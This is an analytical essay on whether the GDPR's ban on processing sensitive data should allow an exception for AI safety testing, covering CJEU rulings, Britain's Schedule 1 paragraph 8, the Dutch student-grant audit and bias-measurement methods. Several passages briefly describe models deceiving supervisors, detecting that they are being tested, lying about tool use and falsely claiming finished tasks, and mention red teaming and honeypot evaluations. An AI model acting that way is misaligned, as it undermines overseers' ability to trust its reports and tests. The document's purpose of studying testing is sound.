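# Exceptions to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data as a model for AI safety testing: design options and the risk of abuse

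## The ban on using sensitive data, and what AI safety testing is

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the European Union's general law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Processing" covers practically anything an organisation can do with that information, including collecting, storing, reading and deleting it. An organisation may process most personal data if it has an acceptable reason and follows the regulation's general rules. However, Article 9(1) prohibits processing data about a short list of topics, and for those an organisation must find an exception before it begins.

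The ban covers data revealing a person's race or ethnic origin, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person uniquely; health data; and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. The regulation calls these special categories of personal data, and they are commonly known as sensitive data. The list is closed, and it leaves out much that people regard as private, such as bank balances. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) points out that it also leaves out age and gender, even though EU law forbids discrimination on both grounds.

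According to Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, these data are singled out because using them can create significant risks to people's fundamental rights and freedoms. One risk is discrimination, since an employer or landlord who learns of someone's illness or faith can turn that person away because of it. The EU's equality directives protect six characteristics from discrimination, and van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, counts four of them among the special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, also treats the processing of such data as a potentially very serious intrusion into private life, whether or not anyone acts on the information afterwards.

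### Two permissions for every use

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6. There are six: the person's consent, performing a contract with that person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. Using sensitive data also requires an exception under Article 9(2).

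The CJEU confirmed the double requirement in December 2023, in case C-667/21, which the German Federal Labour Court had referred to it. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Court held that an organisation must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. The claimant worked for a German medical service that assesses people's fitness for work for a health insurance fund. When he fell ill, the service wrote such an assessment of him, its own employee, and he sued for damages. The ruling concerns only the exception for health care, but the legal site datenrecht.ch argues that the Court's reasoning makes sense only if it holds for all the exceptions. Recital 51 supports that reading, since it applies the ordinary conditions for lawful processing on top of the special ones.

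The point has practical weight because the two lists do not match. Companies rely on legitimate interests for a great deal of what they do without asking anyone, and Article 9(2) contains no equivalent. An AI developer with a sound reason for reading its users' conversations may therefore satisfy Article 6 and still break Article 9. The ten exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR are these:

- (a) the person has given explicit consent for one or more stated purposes;
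- (b) employment, social security and social protection law requires the processing;
- (c) someone's vital interests are at stake and the person is unable to consent;
- (d) a political, philosophical, religious or trade union non-profit uses data on its members and regular contacts;
- (e) the person has manifestly made the data public;
- (f) a legal claim, or the work of a court, requires the data;
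- (g) a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest and sets safeguards;
- (h) health or social care, or occupational medicine, requires the data, under a duty of secrecy;
- (i) a law permits the processing for public health, for instance against cross-border epidemics;
- (j) a law permits archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

Half of the exceptions on the list, points (b), (g), (h), (i) and (j), depend on another legal instrument. This is nearly always an EU or national law, although a collective agreement can serve for (b) and a contract with a health professional for (h). Without such a law, a company that wants to test an AI product can rely on little beyond explicit consent and data that people have made public.

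The exceptions for data that people have "manifestly made public" and for explicit consent are both narrow. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in case C-252/21, a dispute between Facebook's parent company Meta and the German competition authority, held that courts must read the exceptions strictly. People have "manifestly made public" only what they intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make accessible to the general public, and the exception never covers what they disclose about somebody else. Typing a question into a private chat window is not such an act. Explicit consent has a similar limit, since a user cannot consent for the relatives and colleagues she mentions.

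### How far the ban reaches

The CJEU has three times rejected a narrow reading of Article 9(1) that would confine it to medical files, party membership lists and similar records.

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader can usually work out the declarant's sexual orientation from it. Data that are not sensitive in themselves fall under the ban if someone can derive a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction. The Court declined to give some categories weaker protection than others, although the article covers data "revealing"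 ethnic origin or beliefs but data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" might call for a closer link.

Two years later the CJEU (2024) applied this test to ordinary shopping, in case C-21/23. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him. The referring court doubted that the orders were health data, because customers might be buying for someone else. The CJEU answered that the name, the delivery address and the product chosen are health data even if it is only probable that the customer is the patient. It added, following its Meta judgment, that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wants it. An AI tester who is looking only for dangerous behaviour by a machine is therefore still processing health data if the test material contains them. The tester's purpose matters only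 in deciding whether an exception applies.

The Meta judgment also dealt with data sets that mix sensitive and non-sensitive items. Meta had collected information on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. According to the CJEU, when a company collects such a set as a whole and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the ban covers the processing of the entire set if it contains "at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies. This is true whether that item concerns the user or another person.

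This rule on mixed sets is somewhat less secure than the rest. It appears in the Court's preliminary observations but not in the formal ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*. It also may not cover a company that can separate the items on arrival. Still, no later judgment discussed here has narrowed the rule, and the 2024 ruling points towards a broader reading.

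In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. An earlier draft would have changed how the GDPR treats sensitive data, according to Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025), but the Commission removed that change before publication. The amendments are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

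### Why chatbot conversations contain sensitive data

A woman might ask a chatbot whether her husband, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, can safely fast during Ramadan. Her question contains information about his health and very probably reveals his religion. Together with the name on her account, the word "husband" also lets the company infer her sexual orientation. She has not ticked a box marked "health" or "religion", and the company did not ask for any of this information, but under the three judgments that makes no difference as long as the husband or the wife is identifiable. An account with an email address attached will normally make her identifiable.

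One such question is enough to bring a whole collection under the ban, and a large collection is very likely to contain one. Suppose that only one conversation in 10,000 contained anything sensitive, which is surely far too low for a product that people consult about their illnesses and marriages. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would then have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 22,000, of containing no sensitive data. Under the Meta judgment, the only way to avoid the problem is to separate the sensitive items from the rest on arrival, which is hard to do with free text. Software can flag the word "diabetes", but it will miss many of the indirect disclosures that the CJEU also counts as sensitive data.

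A company can avoid the ban by making its data truly anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to data that are no longer personal, as Ruohonen notes. The same goes for synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones without describing any real person. Deleting names and email addresses usually doesn't make data anonymous. If the company keeps a key that links each conversation to an account, the data are only pseudonymised and the ban still applies. Even without a key, a long conversation about someone's job, town and divorce may identify that person. The company also has to process the original text to remove the identifying details.

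### Frontier AI and the testing of it

Frontier AI is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product around it, including its interface, instructions and filters. The nearest category in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for both, is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

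The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a hospital answers patients' questions with a chatbot bought from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the provider of the system. If the firm built its product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider of the model. The GDPR instead places its duties mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. In this example, the controller could be any of the three, or an outside tester who receives the conversations and decides what to do with them.

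Safety testing means examining a model or system for harmful behaviour, before or after release. Before release, testers typically give a model large numbers of prepared questions and score the answers to see, for example, whether it gives useful help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also attack the model to learn whether a persistent or devious user could get past its safeguards, a practice known as red teaming. For models that act on their own, testers build simulated workplaces and watch whether the model deceives its supervisors or exceeds its instructions. After release, a company can search real users' conversations for harm that the prepared questions did not reveal, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a depressed user to harm himself.

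Developers do most AI safety testing themselves, and the AI Act requires them to do it for models with systemic risk. Governments have also built some capacity to test models. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, the United States set up a counterpart in its Department of Commerce soon afterwards, and the European Commission's AI Office has powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models. Outside organisations test models too. The American non-profit METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete unaided, Apollo Research in London looks for deception, and the security company Gray Swan specialises in attacks on safeguards. These organisations usually get access to a model by agreement with its developer, but the company that runs the service generally keeps the records of users' conversations to itself.

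The EU has already lifted the ban for one kind of test, which is testing AI for bias. A bank that wants to know whether its AI system refuses mortgages to members of an ethnic minority has to know which applicants belong to it. As van Bekkum explains, deleting ethnicity from the system's inputs does not solve the problem, because a postcode can act as a proxy for it. The AI Act therefore lets developers use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, and an amendment in force since July 2026 has widened that permission in a new Article 4a. The permission does not cover tests for deception, help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm, however serious the danger. Should the law also have an exception for testing AI for these other harms?

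## Which safety tests need personal or sensitive data

An exception for safety testing would be worth having only if testers need the data, and whether they do depends on the test. Tests for dangerous knowledge need almost no personal data, but tests for unequal treatment usually don't work without it. The other common tests fall in between.

| Test | Usual material | What real people's data add |
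|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge in biology or cyber attack | Questions written by experts, practice networks | Almost nothing |
| Leakage of memorised personal data | The training data, or invented records planted in it | Proof that a particular person's data have leaked |
| Responses to users in crisis | Simulated conversations and difficult cases from real use | Realistic wording, and how often failures happen |
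| Detection of misuse in conversation logs | Real conversations | The misuse itself, and the rate of false alarms |
| Unequal treatment of groups | The system's results, matched with group membership | In most cases, the comparison itself |

Testing whether an image generator will produce child abuse material is a separate problem because the material itself is illegal. Britain has created a legal defence for authorised testers.

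### Dangerous knowledge and memorised data

To find out whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, a tester asks it technical questions and compares its answers with those of specialists. To test whether it can carry out a cyber attack, the tester gives it a practice network with known weaknesses and records how far it gets. The network's employees and passwords can be invented, since real ones would add nothing to the test. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes genetic data only when they concern a person, so it does not cover the genome of a virus.

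Tests for deception also rely on invented situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, a scenario that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. It also warns that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can detect a test.

Real users' data become relevant when a developer wants to know how often a released model gives dangerous help. Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), say in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the company counts biological risk among the harms it tracks in ChatGPT conversations. A question about a pathogen rarely reveals the asker's health or religion, but the logs fall under the ban because users reveal such details in other messages.

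Tests for leakage do process personal data, but they don't require the developer to collect any more of it. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, including names, addresses and medical details that someone once posted online. A tester checks for this by giving the model the start of a passage and seeing whether it produces the rest. The developer already holds that passage, having used it to train the model.

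A developer can also plant invented records in the training data, such as a fictional patient's diagnosis, and later try to extract them. These records show how readily the model memorises text it has seen once or ten times, and they harm nobody if they leak. They cannot show that a real person's diagnosis has leaked, because that requires comparing the model's output with the real record. If a woman wants to know whether a chatbot reveals her illness, the tester needs only her record, and she can consent to its use. But a general search for leaked diagnoses requires access to the training data.

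### Users in crisis

A random sample of chatbot users would include few people with severe mental health problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, or seven in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore picks difficult cases on purpose. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for mental health and emotional reliance built around situations its models were still handling badly. Independent clinicians grade some of the answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, also reports results on challenging requests from real use, alongside human red teaming.

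A collection of hard cases shows whether a model can fail and whether its successor fails less, but not how often users encounter the failure. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of average use. Simulation has the same limitation. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, so the company doesn't have to use any patient's words. A clinician can probably write a convincing patient, but nobody can make up a set of patients in the right proportions or include kinds of conversation that nobody thought of.

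*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides the best evidence that real conversations add something to safety testing. The researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and automatically removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The researchers used these counts to forecast the newer model's behaviour, then checked the forecast by repeating the count on its real conversations after release.

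When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's selected hard prompts. The model also classified the replays as tests far less often than it did traditional tests, and about as often as it did real use.

These results are promising, but they cover only thirteen cases. In the main forecast, for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One failure, in which the model misused its search tool as a calculator, was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

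The researchers did this work without a safety-testing exception. They used only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and they left out temporary chats and business accounts. Under the GDPR, however, such a setting may not count as explicit consent, and removing names may not have made the conversations anonymous. The study is therefore good evidence that the data are useful, but not that a European company could lawfully use them.

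### Misuse in conversation logs

To find fraudsters or would-be attackers among its users, a company has to search their real conversations. Testing the search software is easier, because a tester can write a thousand fraudulent conversations, mix them with harmless ones and count how many of the fraudulent ones the software catches.

False alarms are harder to measure this way. If one conversation in 100,000 involves real misuse and the software wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Testers can learn the false-alarm rate only by running the software on ordinary conversations, including those about illnesses, family quarrels and unfinished crime novels. Invented conversations tend to be either obviously innocent or obvious misuse, so they would make the software look more accurate than it is. New forms of misuse are also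 hard to test for, because testers can't write examples of a trick they haven't heard of.

### Unequal treatment of groups

A chatbot's tester can check for some unequal treatment without data on real people. She can submit the same job application under two names that suggest different origins and compare the replies. This shows whether the chatbot reacts to the name, but not whether it works worse for a real minority whose members have different careers, write differently or live in different places. To find that out, the tester has to know which users belong to the minority.

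She also needs enough of them. Suppose that an AI system makes mistakes for 10% of one group and 15% of another. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). If one of the groups makes up 2% of users, a random sample must have about 34,000 people to include 680 of its members. Comparing the small group with everyone else in the sample reduces the total needed, because the larger comparison group adds precision. The tester then needs about 20,000 people if the small group has the higher error rate, and about 15,000 if it has the lower one.

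If she already knew who belonged to the small group, she could choose 680 members and 680 others and leave out the remaining 32,600 people. Knowing one sensitive fact about people can therefore reduce the total personal data a test uses.

Guessed labels have the opposite effect. If the two groups are equally large and software guesses membership correctly 80% of the time, a fifth of each guessed group belongs to the other one, so the error rates appear to be 11% and 14%. The visible gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the tester needs about 1,900 people per group to detect it.

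The loss is far greater for a small minority. If a group makes up 2% of users and the software is again 80% accurate, more than nine in ten of the people it labels as members do not belong to the group. The visible gap falls to about a third of a percentage point, and the tester would need about 350,000 people to detect it.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

A Dutch case shows how much an auditor can learn without data on individuals' ethnicity. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the national education agency, DUO, used a simple algorithm to help find students who falsely claimed to have moved out. It gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Officials then reviewed the list and chose students for home visits.

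Ethnicity was not one of these factors, but two of them, lower-level vocational education and living a short distance from one's parents, turned out to be proxies for a non-European migration background. Van Bekkum uses a version of this case to argue that an organisation must collect ethnicity data to test such factors. In the actual audit, DUO and its auditors tested them without collecting any.

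The consultancy PwC first analysed migration statistics by postcode, but could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated like cases alike. DUO then turned to Statistics Netherlands, which knows where residents and their parents were born. Statistics Netherlands matched its records with DUO's and returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, defined by characteristics such as age, education and the outcome of a home visit. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld figures for very small groups. The non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit analysed the results, which cover more than 300,000 grant recipients.

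The main findings in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) cover the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014. Of these students, 22% had a non-European migration background, and the algorithm rated them high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Officials selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

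The totals also showed that most of the problem lay in the human selection step, which made the bias worse. Among students whom the algorithm had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed this. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudiced officials were responsible, and notes that work instructions can have the same effect as prejudice, for instance by exempting student houses from visits.

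The auditors could not tell whether students with a migration background broke the rules more often, because DUO had checked these students more often and a separate random sample was too small. The figures also count the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch, so they cannot reveal any bias against this group.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, examined what an auditor could have found without data on origin. Their software sorts students into clusters that differ in how often the algorithm rates them high risk. The algorithm rated 50% of students in one cluster high risk, against 3% and 19% in the other two. That cluster contained many vocational students and many who lived near their parents, so the software had identified roughly the right people. But the researchers needed figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate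 that 41% of the cluster had a non-European background, against 10% and 17% in the others. They accept that the software cannot establish discrimination by itself.

The Dutch government apologised in March 2024 after PwC's report, before this evidence was available, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts. It later announced €61 million in compensation. The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had broken the GDPR in checks on about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance. The government apologised on weaker evidence, but measuring the bias and tracing it through each step required the data on origin.

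In this case, only the statistics office needed individual ethnicity data, not the tester. This arrangement suits a public agency in a country that registers where everyone's parents were born. A chatbot company usually has no such office to turn to, and may know its users only by an email address. Algorithm Audit acknowledges that many organisations, including companies, cannot take this kind of measurement because they lack access to the sensitive data.

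### How good the substitutes are

The AI Act's bias exception applies only where bias cannot be effectively detected and corrected using other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. If a safety-testing exception had the same condition, the range of tests it covered would depend on how well these substitutes work.

**Synthetic data** can replace real records in some bias tests. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers an auditor who has one data set on a bank's applicants that omits ethnicity and another, such as a census, that records it. The method uses both to estimate how the characteristics are related, generates artificial applicants and runs the bank's model on them. The fairness scores were close to those from real data.

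The method is weakest where it joins the two sources. Neither source records everything about the same person, so the method must rely on characteristics that both record, such as age and income. If minority applicants differ from others in a way that these characteristics do not capture, the artificial applicants will lack that difference. To account for this uncertainty, a later paper of the same name, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), calculates every combination that fits both sources, which gives the auditor a range for the unfairness instead of a single figure.

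Another method starts from complete real records and generates synthetic ones under a mathematical limit on what they can reveal about any individual. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) tested this on three real data sets, including one on diabetes, and concluded that meaningful fairness audits are possible. But as van Bekkum points out, a developer can make representative synthetic data only from a representative real sample. Someone therefore still needs permission to use that sample, even if the tester never sees it.

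**Consenting volunteers** can supply real conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five newer models and used the failure rates to predict those in private ChatGPT conversations. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is still useful because the most common failures were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest.

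The errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, as for other failures. Rare failures are also easy to miss, because a sample of 100,000 conversations gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if it occurs in at least about three conversations per 100,000. About two thirds of the chats contained no more than two messages from the user, too few to show a chatbot gradually encouraging someone to harm themselves. People who know that a chat will be published may also leave out their most serious problems.

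Volunteers can also state their ethnicity, but they may not be typical. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated theirs, and that these members differ systematically from the rest. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it could find the direction of a bias but could not reliably measure its size.

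**Inferred labels** are LinkedIn's main solution. The company estimates each member's ethnicity from surname and location, using American census tables. It assigns each member probabilities for six categories instead of a single label, so each member counts partly towards every group's average. Members whose name and location don't clearly suggest one group shrink the measured differences between groups, much as wrong guesses do in the example above.

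The method would be hard to use in Europe. Osoba and colleagues note that the EU has no common set of ethnic categories, and that the distinctions linked to disadvantage, such as Roma descent, religion or migration status, vary from country to country. Guessing people's ethnicity instead of asking them also probably does not take the test outside the ban, because the CJEU treats deduced facts as sensitive data.

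**Encrypted computation** limits who can see the ethnicity estimates. At LinkedIn, one team holds the ethnicity probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. Both encrypt their tables and match members by encrypted ID number. The first team then sums the encrypted results, weighted by the probabilities, and the second team decrypts only the final figures for each group. Neither team sees a member's identity, ethnicity estimate and results together. In a trial on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003.

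LinkedIn has tested two real ranking systems in this way and found no statistically significant differences between groups. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company counts a difference only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, a stricter requirement than the usual significance test. The uncertain labels had also already shrunk any measured gap, and encryption protects the labels but does not make them more accurate.

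Testing the software also cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system without the two-team arrangement. The method suits sums and averages, but would help little when someone needs to read a conversation and judge whether the chatbot's advice was dangerous. LinkedIn also has to produce the ethnicity estimates in readable form before encrypting them, so it would still need an exception in Europe.

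**Automated summaries of logs** reduce how much private text people read. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, check whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the problems by theme. Staff can then start with a list of themes instead of transcripts. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

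This gives users more privacy, but it changes less legally, because the GDPR covers processing by software as well as by people. A summary can also create new sensitive data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT notice signs of self-harm or violence that emerge over time. A note that a particular user may be suicidal is health data, and it is easier to find and misuse than the long conversation behind it. Summaries contain only the problems the software recognised, so somebody still has to read a sample of the original conversations to find what it missed.

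## Exceptions for a substantial public interest

A developer whose test does not work with invented or anonymous data needs an exception under Article 9(2) of the GDPR. Point (g), the substantial public interest exception, is potentially the broadest because it can apply in any field. However, it is available only if a legislature has already approved the purpose by law.

### What Article 9(2)(g) requires

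Point (g) lifts the ban if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and has a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and provide suitable and specific measures to protect people's rights and interests.

The GDPR does not define "substantial public interest", but the phrase excludes purely commercial aims. A company that wants to release a better chatbot sooner has a private interest in testing it. Preventing discrimination and stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide are much stronger candidates.

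The processing must also be necessary. In case C-184/20, on Lithuanian declarations of private interests, the CJEU accepted that fighting corruption is an important aim but held that publishing the name of a declarant's partner online went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also held that a public authority's lack of resources could not justify the intrusion. By the same reasoning, a tester could hardly justify using real conversations merely because invented ones cost more.

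The exception must have a basis in EU or national law, so company policies, contracts and foreign statutes do not qualify. According to Recital 41, the law need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how it applies to them. A general duty to test is therefore unlikely to be enough. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but the provision does not mention sensitive data or set safeguards for the people whose data a tester might use.

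Both the law itself and what each company does under it must be proportionate. The EU's Data Retention Directive made phone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications for at least six months to help the police. The CJEU struck it down as disproportionate in 2014, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. A law that let AI developers keep every conversation in case they needed it for a future test would have much the same weakness.

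The requirement to respect the essence of the right to data protection is easier to meet. The CJEU found that even the Data Retention Directive left that essence intact, in part because it included some rules on data security. The requirement probably excludes only a law that removes the protection altogether, such as one that lets developers use anyone's medical history for any purpose without security rules or oversight.

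The safeguards must be suitable and specific, so a law that only tells companies to obey the GDPR would not be enough. The lawmaker has to choose measures that fit the data and the purpose, such as a deadline for deleting the data or a ban on using test data to make decisions about the people in it.

A company that relies on legitimate interests under Article 6 weighs its own interests against other people's. Under Article 9(2)(g), the lawmaker weighs the interests at stake in advance, and the company can decide only whether its test falls within the law.

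### Paragraph 8 of the British Schedule 1

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on sensitive data after leaving the EU, and its *Data Protection Act 2018* contains unusually detailed provisions under point (g). Schedule 1 to the Act lists "conditions" that allow organisations to use sensitive data for particular purposes, from preventing fraud to keeping doping out of sport. Twenty-three of these conditions are for a substantial public interest, according to *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

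Paragraph 8, on "equality of opportunity or treatment", is the condition closest to AI testing. It covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sexual orientation, and specifies which groups an organisation may compare using each kind of data. An organisation may use ethnicity data to compare ethnic groups, and health data to compare people with different states of physical or mental health. The paragraph does not cover political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, or data about a person's sex life.

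The organisation must need the data to find out, or keep under review, whether these groups enjoy equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain equality. Parliament has accepted that this aim is in the substantial public interest, so the organisation does not have to prove it. The condition applies to any organisation and any technology, and an employer could use it to check its human interviewers.

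Three restrictions apply:

- The organisation may not process the data for measures or decisions about a particular person in the data set.
- The processing must not be likely to cause substantial damage or substantial distress to anyone.
- People can give written notice that the organisation must stop processing their data. They need not give a reason, and the organisation has a reasonable period in which to comply.

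The organisation also needs what the Act calls an "appropriate policy document", explaining how the organisation will comply with the general principles of data protection and how long it expects to keep the data. It must show the document to the ICO on request but does not need approval before it begins a test, so the ICO may learn of the test only after a complaint.

The right to object is also weaker for chatbot users than for job applicants. An applicant who fills in a form about her religion knows that the employer has that information. A man whose sister has described his depression to a chatbot almost certainly does not know, and so cannot object.

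### How far paragraph 8 covers AI testing

The ICO accepts that an organisation can use paragraph 8 to test AI for discrimination. In its example, an employer scores CVs with an AI system that does not use religion but might penalise previous jobs or qualifications that act as proxies for it. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and compares the scores.

Paragraph 8 does not cover every way of making the system fairer. The employer might want to give the AI system each applicant's disability status so that it can allow for career gaps. The ICO says that paragraph 8 cannot support this, because the system would then use the data in decisions about particular people. Retraining a system on more varied data is different because it involves no decisions about the people in the training set. But paragraph 8 mentions only identifying inequality and keeping it under review,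 so it is a less secure basis for correcting bias than for measuring it.

The guidance also states that an organisation that collected data on the basis of consent needs fresh consent before using them for a new purpose, even a compatible one. If users had agreed to share their conversations for one purpose, an AI developer could not use them to test another product without asking those users again.

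Paragraph 8 offers little help in testing for harms other than bias. A British company could rely on it to check whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people with depression than to other people. But it would not cover searching conversation logs for fraudsters or counting how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, because neither compares groups. The search for fraudsters also leads to decisions about particular users. A company could try to reframe the self-harm count as a test of whether the chatbot treats people with a mental illness as well as everyone else, but the company could then use only the data needed for that comparison.

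Other conditions in Schedule 1 might fill part of the gap. Paragraph 10 covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts where asking for consent would defeat the purpose, which could fit a search for fraud. Paragraph 18 covers protecting children and adults at risk from harm, either as particular individuals or as a type of person. A developer might argue that a self-harm test protects suicidal users as a type. Neither condition mentions AI testing, and both require the organisation to show a substantial public interest in its own case, which paragraph 8 does not.

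### The ICO's expectations of model developers

On 8 October 2026, the ICO set out what it expects of companies that develop generative AI models. *Mind the gap*, Jameson's comparison of British and EU guidance, lists the five topics the ICO covered: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models themselves contain personal data, and sensitive data. Jameson calls the last a known problem without a solution, since no Article 9 exception fits model development neatly. Lawyers were already debating which exception covers sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, according to Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*.

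On the same day, the ICO announced that ten developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. It also said that current training practices still make it hard to comply with British law, and that it is raising the problem with the government, as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The statement concerns training rather than testing, but if the existing conditions do not comfortably cover collecting training data, a developer has little reason to assume they cover searching private conversations.

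The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has suggested another approach in draft guidelines on collecting text from the web. The suggestion draws on a CJEU ruling about search engines. According to Jameson, the EDPB thinks that incidental collection of sensitive data may sometimes fall outside the ban if four conditions are met. The processing must resemble a search engine's activity, the developer must not have intended to collect sensitive data, it must have been genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the material would include such data, and the developer must take measures against spreading the data.

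Most safety tests on real conversations would not meet these conditions. A tester who selects conversations about suicide is deliberately looking for health data. Even a tester who takes a random sample knows from experience that some users discuss their illnesses. A company's private logs also have little in common with a search engine's index of public pages.

### Consent, research and public health

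Suppose a company wants to examine conversations in which users mentioned suicidal thoughts, to learn how often its chatbot encouraged those thoughts. Paragraph 8 does not clearly cover this, and the EU has no equivalent law for it. The company might instead rely on the exceptions for explicit consent, scientific research or public health.

Explicit consent needs no separate law. The user must agree to a specific purpose by a clear statement or action, so a setting that is on by default does not count. She must also be free to refuse without being put at a disadvantage. Free refusal is easier to offer for a chatbot than for a job application, since the company can provide the same service to users who refuse.

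However, users who consent may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the chatbot gave dangerous replies to 50 of 1,000 users in crisis, and 20% of those 50 consent to the test, compared with 60% of the others. The company would then see 10 dangerous cases among 580 users, a rate of 1.7% instead of the true 5%. Users can also withdraw consent later.

The exception for scientific research in Article 9(2)(j) is a better fit for a single careful study. The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB has described scientific research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A study that replays conversations to see whether one model's failures predict another's could meet that description. Routine checks before every release look more like quality control than research.

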